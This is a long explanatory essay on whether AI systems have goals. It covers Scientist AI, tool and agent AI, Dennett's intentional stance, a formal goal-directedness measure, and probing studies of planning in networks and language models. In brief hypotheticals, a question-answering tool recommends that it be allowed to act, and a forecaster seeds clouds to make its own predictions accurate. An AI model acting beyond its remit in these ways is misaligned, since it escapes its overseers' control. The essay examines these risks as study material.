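*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which has two parts. The first, the world model, produces theories about what causes the data it has received, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. The second receives a question and a possible answer, and gives the probability that the answer is true. If two theories are equally plausible, and one implies a 20 per cent chance that a drug causes harm while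 the other implies none, the system should report 10 per cent. While a language model learns what people tend to write, Scientist AI would treat the fact that someone wrote a statement as something to explain, and would separately estimate the probability that the statement is true.

Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier that learns to match the frequencies in its data isn't goal-directed, but they say it becomes so if its designers give one category twice the weight.

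Suppose 40 per cent of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour. An ordinary classifier should learn to report a 40 per cent chance. A classifier trained with double weight on tumour scans should report about 57 per cent, because 2 × 0.4 / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.57. The weighting makes missing a tumour the worse mistake. This is a preference between errors and gives the classifier no reason to prefer that patients have tumours, so the example is weaker than the chess program as a case of preferring one state of the world to another.

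Even a system that only answers questions affects the world if people act on its answers. Suppose everyone trusts a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail. If the estimate is 95 per cent, people withdraw their money and the bank probably fails, whereas if it is 2 per cent, they leave their money there and the bank probably survives. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if its forecast had no effect. They also want to train the system on fixed data, because a system that sought accuracy over the long run could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

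The researchers who proposed Scientist AI acknowledge that someone could easily turn it into part of an agent. A program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and report what happened. Scientist AI might still have no preference about the result, but the combined system would act to bring it about. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend this itself. If someone whose resources include a very capable AI asks for the best plan for using them, the best plan may be to let the AI act.

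### Choosing what to think about

The objection to all these models is that a reasoner with limited time has to choose what to think about, and seems to need a standard for choosing. The forum essay *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes this argument. A mathematician with a free afternoon could try to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, or could work out more digits of π. Both would increase her knowledge, so something else has to make one a better use of the afternoon.

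Logical induction doesn't solve this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about", and that there is no obvious way to make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. It succeeds by bringing in every efficient trader in turn, which is partly why it is so slow. They suggest that a practical reasoner might use a partly trained market to learn which facts are related, but something else would have to decide where the reasoner should spend its time.

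In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) makes choice central to intelligence. He points out that systems learn faster if they can choose which examples to study, how long to spend on each, and which experiment to do next. Suppose a program worked originally but is broken 1,000 versions later, and an engineer wants to find the first broken version. She would need 999 tests to be sure of finding it if she had to choose them all in advance, but only ten if she could choose each test after seeing the last result, because she could halve the range each time.

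Gwern also argues that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true of the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but a company gets whatever agent its training produces, and that agent may be worse at answering questions than a system trained only for that.

Many of Gwern's examples of action also take place inside the system. A neural network that gives more weight to some words than to others is "choosing" in his sense, but the choice affects nothing outside the system. Calling every system that makes such choices an agent would settle the argument by broadening the definition to include Scientist AI and most existing tools.

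### Is accuracy a goal?

Something can meet a standard for good reasoning without having that standard as a goal, just as a map can be accurate without having accuracy as a goal. The same is true of a program whose designers have fixed what it attends to. For example, a program that looks for the cause of a fault might always check the most recently edited file first. The programmer chose this rule to save time, and the program, like Alexander's robot, only follows the rule it was given.

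Such a program has the robot's weakness too. If the fault is in an old file, it may waste hours searching new ones. A better program would detect that the rule was failing and try another, so it would need some way to compare methods, such as how much each one reduces its uncertainty. Its search would then be directed towards finding the answer, which is a goal in the broad sense of any outcome that behaviour is directed towards.

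But this goal is about the program's own state of knowledge, and it need not include any preference about the rest of the world. For example, suppose two weather forecasters both try to be accurate. One can only decide which measurements to analyse, so accuracy guides only its thinking. The other can also send out aircraft to seed clouds, and chooses whatever will make its forecasts most accurate. After forecasting rain, it may try to make it rain, so accuracy also guides what it does to the world.

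Bengio and colleagues want to build a system like the first forecaster. Whether they can depends on keeping the system's choice of calculations separate from effects on the world. This becomes harder as the system needs more from outside the computer. A calculation changes only the computer, but an experiment requires using a laboratory and perhaps persuading someone to pay for it.

The objection from limited time is therefore right that flexible reasoning needs something to aim at, at least when nobody else has settled what to think about and how. But this doesn't mean an intelligent system must care about anything beyond the answer. A person can provide the question, and the system can work on it without preferring any particular answer. The claim that intelligence requires goals is plausible if answering a question counts as a goal, but much less so if goals must be preferences about how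 the world turns out.

### How has Gwern's forecast fared?

Gwern predicted that people would prefer agents to tools for economic reasons, and that agents would also be more intelligent. His economic argument is that people slow machines down. If a person's checks take up half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed. He also cites the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose between moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake.

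The economic forecast has been largely accurate. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because customers want agents. The systems that complete day-long software tasks in 2026 read files, run tests and decide what to try next. If one of them could only give advice, a person would have to carry out each step and report the result. If the person spent two minutes on each of 30 tests, that would add an hour to work that might otherwise take ten minutes. Many tools remain, such as translation programs and route planners, because people often want only an answer.

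The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models get much of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people have already written. Bengio and colleagues don't count this training as goal-directed, and say that goals usually come from later training on instructions and human feedback. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Language models have therefore learned more from prediction than his emphasis on action would suggest.

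But later training has added a great deal. Choi notes that reasoning models have the same design as other language models but are rewarded in training for working through a problem before they answer. They can try an approach, find that it fails and switch to another. This supports Gwern's view that choosing how to think makes a system more capable. However, a model can do all this and still only produce an answer, such as a mathematical proof.

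The success of agents doesn't show that they would outperform the best possible system built only to answer questions. Agents have mostly been compared with language models used as tools, and those models learned from text written by people with goals. Scientist AI would be a different kind of system, but when Bengio and colleagues proposed it, they knew of no one who had tried the methods it would need at the scale of the leading AI models.

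## Can a system's goals be identified from its behaviour?

Someone who watches Alexander's blue-shooting robot will probably credit it with a goal that its program doesn't contain. People make such guesses about animals, machines and one another all the time, and most of the guesses work. But philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether, when a guess works, the system really has that goal or the goal is only a convenient way to describe it.

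### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its materials. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it is supposed to. We can usually predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we need the physical stance to predict what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we work out what a rational agent in the thing's situation ought to believe and want, and predict that the thing will act on those beliefs and desires.

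Dennett's main rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the agent with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, we don't believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded. For desires, we start with basic ones such as food and comfort, and add whatever the agent thinks will help it get them. We can then predict, for example, that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Such predictions are often rough. Dennett later wrote that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of 30.

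Dennett also applied the intentional stance to clams, apple trees and lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best way to the ground. In his view, any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. He considered whether having a belief is an objective matter, like having a virus, or a matter of interpretation, like having style, and concluded that belief is objective but that we can detect it only by taking the stance. In a passage reproduced on a Lancaster University page, *The intentional stance*, he imagined Martians who could predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index from the movements of subatomic particles. He argued that they would be missing something real if they never saw brokers and bids.

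In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained how something can be real yet visible only from a certain point of view. He used a picture of 900 dots in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits. Stating the rule takes far fewer, even if we also have to list printing errors. Each error's position takes about 10 bits, so 20 errors would add only about 200. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

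On one view, a goal is real if it allows a shorter description of behaviour than a list of movements. A commuter's goal of getting to work is real in this sense if "she went to work, but stopped for coffee" is shorter than a list of her movements. Whether it is shorter doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But two people could describe the same morning using different goals, with different exceptions, and both descriptions could be shorter than the list, so more than one goal can be a real pattern in the same behaviour.

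Many philosophers think agency requires more than this. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency, not as agency itself. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity isn't the same thing as the success of that explanation. On List's view, the stance can succeed with something that isn't an agent, so an observer can mistake it for one.

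### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. On their definition, behaviour is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming its pursuit predicts the behaviour better than chance. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

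MEG(π, U) = max over m of E_π[ Σ ( log₂ m(d | o) − log₂(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers the agent's decisions. For each decision, o is what the agent observes, d is the option it takes and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the agent does when it follows π. Each m is a model of how something pursuing U might behave, and m(d | o) is the probability the model assigns to the option the agent takes.

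MacDermott and colleagues choose the models so as to assume as little as possible. For each level of success at U that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. The score uses whichever of these models predicts best, so an agent can be goal-directed without being very competent. For a single decision, each model has the form

m(d | o) = e^(β × u(d, o)) / Σ e^(β × u(d′, o))

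where u(d, o) is the expected utility of option d, and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β sets how strongly the model favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse turns left or right to look for cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. Suppose U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best model predicts that same 90 per cent rate, with a β of about 1.1. Its average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or −0.47, which is about 0.53 bits higher than the −1 scored by a random guess.

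| Mouse | Turns towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at random | 50% | 0 |
| Usually finds the cheese | 80% | 0.28 |
| Nearly always finds it | 90% | 0.53 |
| Always finds it | 100% | 1 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns away from it | 0% | 1 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict its turns. A model with a negative β perfectly predicts the mouse that always avoids the cheese, so that mouse scores 1, though MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give it a negative score instead.

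Scores from separate decisions add up. After ten turns, the 90 per cent mouse has a score of 5.3 bits, so its behaviour is typically about 40 times as probable if it is seeking cheese as if it is turning at random.

Predicting better than chance is a weak test, though. Dennett asked whether the intentional stance is more useful than the other stances, and a simple rule such as "turn towards the smell" would predict the mouse just as well as a goal would. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes a stricter test by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. They compared two explanations of a path through a toy world, that a mechanical device produced it or that an agent chose it in pursuit of a reward, and gave more weight to simpler explanations. Their method classed running in circles as device-like and going straight to a particular zone as agent-like.

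MEG also can't distinguish final goals from means. Suppose a student's choices today can affect next week's exam only through what she knows tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues proved that her MEG score for tomorrow's knowledge must then be at least as high as her score for the exam result. An observer can therefore look for goal-directed behaviour without waiting for the exam, but can't tell from the scores whether she wants the knowledge for its own sake.

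### Is the measure objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a system's goals cannot be identified from its behaviour. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none. No route is better than any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering about. They accept that every mouse then scores 0 for goal-directedness, but point out that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all mice are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse's choice affects anything then depends on how the observer sets up the model.

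These two examples are less damaging than they seem. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures how much evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. The remedy is to add a source of evidence, in this case cheese. In the black hole example, a mouse that always turns left scores 0 when the variable is whether it ends up in the hole, and 1 when the variable is which square it crosses on the way. These scores don't conflict, because they measure goal-directedness with respect to different variables.

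The example with two mice is harder because each can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they move at the same time. If they are competing and one heads away from the cheese, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. Game theory can handle such loops, but it requires assumptions about what the mice know and whether they cooperate, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of choices grows. An experimenter could measure one mouse with a partner that has fixed habits, but the result might not hold for a partner that adapts.

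Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is about how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, for its own sake or to stop feeling hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They make related objections to probes of a system's internal states. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a measurement shows only how the system relates to the framework used to study it.

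We can settle some of these questions by changing the test. Suppose we use cheddar in half the trials and mozzarella in the other half, and the mouse turns towards cheddar 90 per cent of the time but towards mozzarella only 50 per cent. The hypothesis that it wants any cheese has to use the average, 70 per cent, for both, and scores about 0.12 bits a trial. The hypothesis that it wants only cheddar predicts better, scoring about 0.27. If every trial had used cheddar, the two hypotheses would have scored the same. Some finer distinction will remain untested however many trials we run.

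A measure relative to a stated hypothesis can still be sound. A doctor chooses which nuts to include in an allergy test, but that choice doesn't determine how the patient reacts, and a patient who tests negative for peanuts may still be allergic to almonds. Similarly, once we specify the setting, the options and the utility function, the mouse's score is objective. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score can't establish that we tested the right goal, but they don't object to using such measures where the measures' assumptions fit.

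The score still depends heavily on which goal is hypothesised. Any policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score if its own actions count as the goal, as with Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. In a small simulated world with a cliff, they also found that enlarging the area that earned a reward lowered the best policy's score for that reward, because success became easier. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, as it would if those were the only ones rewarded.

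### Beliefs and goals can trade off

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent believes. If the beliefs are unknown, even perfect knowledge of an agent's choices may not reveal its goals. Suppose a woman thinks rain and sun are equally likely. To her, carrying an umbrella is worth 4 in rain and 1 in sun, and going without one is worth 0 in rain and 3 in sun. Her neighbour thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent and has different utilities.

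| | Woman: rain (50%) | Woman: sun (50%) | Expected utility | Neighbour: rain (80%) | Neighbour: sun (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Both take an umbrella. We get the neighbour's utilities by multiplying the woman's by the old probability over the new one, which is 0.5/0.8 for rain and 0.5/0.2 for sun. In general, if p and u are one person's probabilities and utilities, and p′ gives every state some chance, then another person with probabilities p′ and utilities

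u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × p(s) / p′(s)

will make all the same choices. Expected utility depends only on each probability multiplied by the matching utility, and those products haven't changed.

New evidence doesn't help us tell the two people apart either. Suppose they both hear a forecast of sun, and both think such forecasts are three times as likely before sun as before rain. The woman's estimate of the chance of rain falls to 25 per cent and her neighbour's to about 57 per cent, but both now leave their umbrellas at home. Offering them bets before the forecast may not distinguish them either. If a pound were worth the same to the neighbour in rain and sun, the neighbour would rather win one if it rains. But if a pound is worth 0.625 to the neighbour in rain and 2.5 in sun, the neighbour is indifferent between the bets. So is the woman, who thinks rain and sun equally likely and values a pound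 the same in both.

We therefore need an assumption from outside the choices, for example that money is worth the same in any weather. Dennett's rule about beliefs provides another. If the neighbour has lived for years in a place where it rains on half of all days, we should credit the neighbour with knowing that, which rules out the 80 per cent. This is a reasonable guess about the neighbour's mind, but the choices alone don't support it. Jessica Taylor uses the same trade-off to argue against the orthogonality thesis.

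If we know an agent's goal, we can often work out its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. We set the chance of the condition, tell the agent, and see when it switches treatments. Suppose the first treatment works only with the condition, the second works only without it, and the agent switches when the chance reaches 25 per cent. If it values all cures equally, it must think the first treatment is three times as effective for patients with the condition as the second is for patients without it. But it could instead think the treatments are equally effective and care three times as much about curing patients with the condition. Levine notes that without further assumptions, we can't recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour.

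### Predicting behaviour in new settings

A goal that fits everything a system has done so far may not fit what it does next. A thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping a room warm, but if someone connects its output to an air conditioner, it will make a cold room colder. Rohin Shah made a similar point in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a forum essay. If being an agent just means that the intentional stance predicts a system well, he asked, why should the stance keep working in situations nobody has observed? In reply, jbkjr agreed that expecting it to do so requires further assumptions about how the system works.

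*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can predict about such situations. Its main theorems rest on assumptions that make the observer's task fairly easy. The agent always chooses what its world model implies is best, and it has learned exactly what each decision leads to in the original setting. The observer can see the utility the agent is maximising, and only the agent's world model is hidden.

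Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the original setting, A works for two patients in five and B for three in five, so the AI prefers B. It then has to treat patients who also take a new drug that improves blood pressure. Two in five patients had good blood pressure anyway, so the drug changes nothing for them. But the AI has never seen what happens when the drug changes the blood pressure of the other three. Two world models fit everything it has seen:

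| Out of five patients | Blood pressure already good (2) | Other patients, without the drug (3) | Other patients, with the drug: first model | Other patients, with the drug: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works for | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B works for | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the AI has the first model, it expects B to work for four patients who take the drug and A for one, so it chooses B. If it has the second, it expects B to work for two and A for four, so it chooses A. Nobody can tell from its past choices which model it has. The observer knows only that it expects B to help between two fewer and four more patients in five than A does.

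An observer can still make some predictions. If four patients in five had good blood pressure to begin with, and B worked for all four while A worked for none of them, B would be better by at least three patients in five, whatever happened to the fifth. The observer could then be certain that the AI would not choose A. Watching an agent in several settings also narrows the possibilities. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule any of them out.

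Bellot and colleagues then drop the assumption that the observer can see the agent's goal. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, which differs from the test result that doctors use. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can conclude nothing about what the AI will choose in a new setting. If the AI's idea of health agrees with a healthy test result at least 90 per cent of the time, the observer can again make some predictions, though with wider bounds than when the goal is known. These strict limits apply when behaviour is the only evidence. Knowing how a system's designers trained it, or which causes it can take into account, could narrow the possibilities.

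### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, the set of choices an observer has to make first. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it senses. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on one of the observer's choices.

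- Boundary: a man feeling his way with a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick.
- Source of action: a system may count as the cause of what it does under one choice of causal variables and not under another.
- Goal: a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour at all, because every action is then equally good.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

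The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say they have yet to give a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof. Parts of it are weaker than they seem. We have to decide what counts as adapting, much as we have to decide what counts as tall, but a person's height doesn't depend on that decision. The point about boundaries is stronger, because moving the boundary of a learning system can change which policy is best for it. Barandiaran and colleagues could still reply that a cell makes its own boundary, so at least one frame is not the observer's invention.

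Some frames may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, an approach they see as a natural extension of Dennett's view. By that test, crediting a rock with the goal of reaching the bottom of a hill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity, but crediting James's frog with the goal of reaching the air lets us predict that it will find its way round an unfamiliar jar.

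## Do trained networks contain goals and plans?

A trained neural network performs computation. It receives numbers, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and produces other numbers. The results depend on its weights, which training adjusts a little at a time until the outputs improve. Nobody writes a goal or a plan into the weights. If researchers find one there anyway, then goal-directed organisation can arise within a purely computational process.

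Researchers look for plans in two ways. The first is to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts something, such as the network's next move, from the network's activations. These are the numbers that appear in its layers as it runs. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

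### An early classifier

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in general rather than any particular plan. They reasoned that a far-sighted system should resemble one trained on sparse reward, which arrives in only a few situations. They trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some on every token (a word or part of a word) and others, as a stand-in for sparse reward, on one random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations. On models trained with a different set of problems, its ratings were highest for those scored on one token, lower for those scored on ten, and lowest for those scored on every token.

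The classifier had clearly learned something that carried over to new models. But its makers' examples defined what it learned, and those examples were models that differed in how many tokens were scored during training. Scoring a model on one random token doesn't obviously give it a distant goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers using such methods collect examples of goal-directed systems and hope the probe will generalise from them. Without an exact definition of goal-directedness, nobody can properly check whether the probe has done so.

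They also argue that different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. As an illustration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used separate classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against finding goals inside networks than it sounds, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and Xu and Rivera used activations instead. The networks also only sorted points into groups, so they had no outcome in the world to pursue.

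They also object that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese but register only that it is looking for something yellow. An investigator who examined only the inside of the mouse could not then learn that the goal was cheese.

These are good reasons to distrust a general detector of goals. They apply less to a probe for one specific plan, because experimenters can change that plan and see what happens.

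### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned by trial and error to play on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Its builders gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure.

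For each square, the probes predicted whether the network would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network ran. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving.

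Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built 200 levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where the player could push one of the boxes along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases in the first set and 80.6 per cent in the second. With patterns from untrained probes, the figures for the same layer were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

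*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of this kind makes its plans. Some parts of the network's memory store future moves, and the weights connecting them encode how each move changes a position, which forms part of a model of the game. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a planned route and erase its last steps, so the network can extend another route instead. A programmer would recognise this as backtracking, which the network learned from training alone.

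### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token at a time. A model could write rhyming verse by improvising, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or by planning, choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, recounts the best-known evidence of planning, which researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these patterns and adding one for "green" changed the last word, but only when done at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a pattern made the model end its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time, but the researchers found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems.

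Later work shows why researchers need to change a network's activations as well as read them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe just after it. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, even though the information was also present at the line break.

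*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar division. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model, while changing it at the line break worked only in some, including Claude Haiku and Gemma3 27B. The paper counts both as planning. The evidence from the last word is weaker, though, because changing a model's record of the word it had to rhyme with would change the rhyme even if the model were improvising.

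If a model plans a rhyme, the words before the rhyme should prepare for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a test of this in the Qwen-3 family. When the researchers strengthened the internal patterns for a new rhyme in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed. But when they gave a model those same leading words without strengthening the patterns, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The leading words had apparently done little to commit it to the new rhyme.

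In September 2026, Jacopin looked for plans in four much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he replaced all the activity at the line break, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. He interprets this as limiting where the Anthropic result applies, not refuting it. Some networks therefore plan rhymes and others produce them without planning, so we can't tell from good verse alone whether a network planned it.

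### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model could see the whole map and reason in words before each step. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, and their obstacle density ranged from 0 (an open floor) to 1 (a maze with no circular paths) in steps of 0.2. For each of the 30 combinations of width and density, the model tried ten grids ten times each.

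About 97 per cent of the model's steps were the best available on the smallest grids, and about 79 per cent on the largest. Density mattered more than size, with accuracy falling from 100 per cent on open floors to about 67 per cent in the full mazes. The researchers also mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. A model that had only learned to move up and to the right would have failed on many of the altered grids.

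Other grids contained a key:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door on the way | 100% | 100% |
| Same kind of grid, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The model used the key perfectly when it needed it, but it also tended to move towards the key when it was useless. In the grids with no door, 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In the grids with two routes, it reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key, where it succeeded 75.5 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games.

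They then used probes to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid, classifying each square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor. The classifications were right about 75 per cent of the time just before the model reasoned and about 60 per cent just after. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time on grids where the more complex one reached 76. The reconstruction was imprecise, especially for the walls, but the best estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

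On average, about 58 per cent of the model's mistaken steps would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the figure needs a comparison, because on an open floor two of the four possible steps often lead towards the goal. Many mistakes would therefore count as correct by chance even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. Across the grid sizes, more of the model's steps were also correct on the true map than on the decoded one, about 87 per cent against 82.5.

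Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten steps all at once. Using activations from before the model reasoned, it got the first step right 41.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25, and the first five steps all right 7.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 0.1. Using activations from after the model reasoned, it got the first step right 66.5 per cent of the time but was less accurate on steps further ahead. The 66.5 per cent figure is weak evidence of planning, since the model has usually settled on its next step by then.

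These results mostly come from decoding. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, where the probes had read the map, had no effect. Replacing every layer's record of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the map the probes found to make its choices.

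### Using an ability and having it

A system can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. The behavioural score of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so with this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

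In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were imprecise. The researchers first tested how well each model measured a block when that was its only task, then calculated how tall a tower this skill would allow. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres, the model's skill would allow 17, and it builds one of 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

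All eight models in the study took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and their ranking was roughly the same across tasks. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified tower but no better than the others when it also had to choose the design. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

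Everitt and colleagues studied only behaviour, without decoding or changing anything inside the models. They measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score could have been pursuing another goal. For example, training may have taught it to keep its answers short, even at the expense of the tower. The study also dates from spring 2025, and later systems that complete day-long software tasks may well make fuller use of their abilities, though the distinction between having an ability and using it will still apply to them.

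### What a capable agent must know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one broad class of agents needs one. They assume a world with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state.

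The agent receives a goal as an input and follows a fixed rule for pursuing it. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the probability that some action leads from one state to another, an observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

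√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

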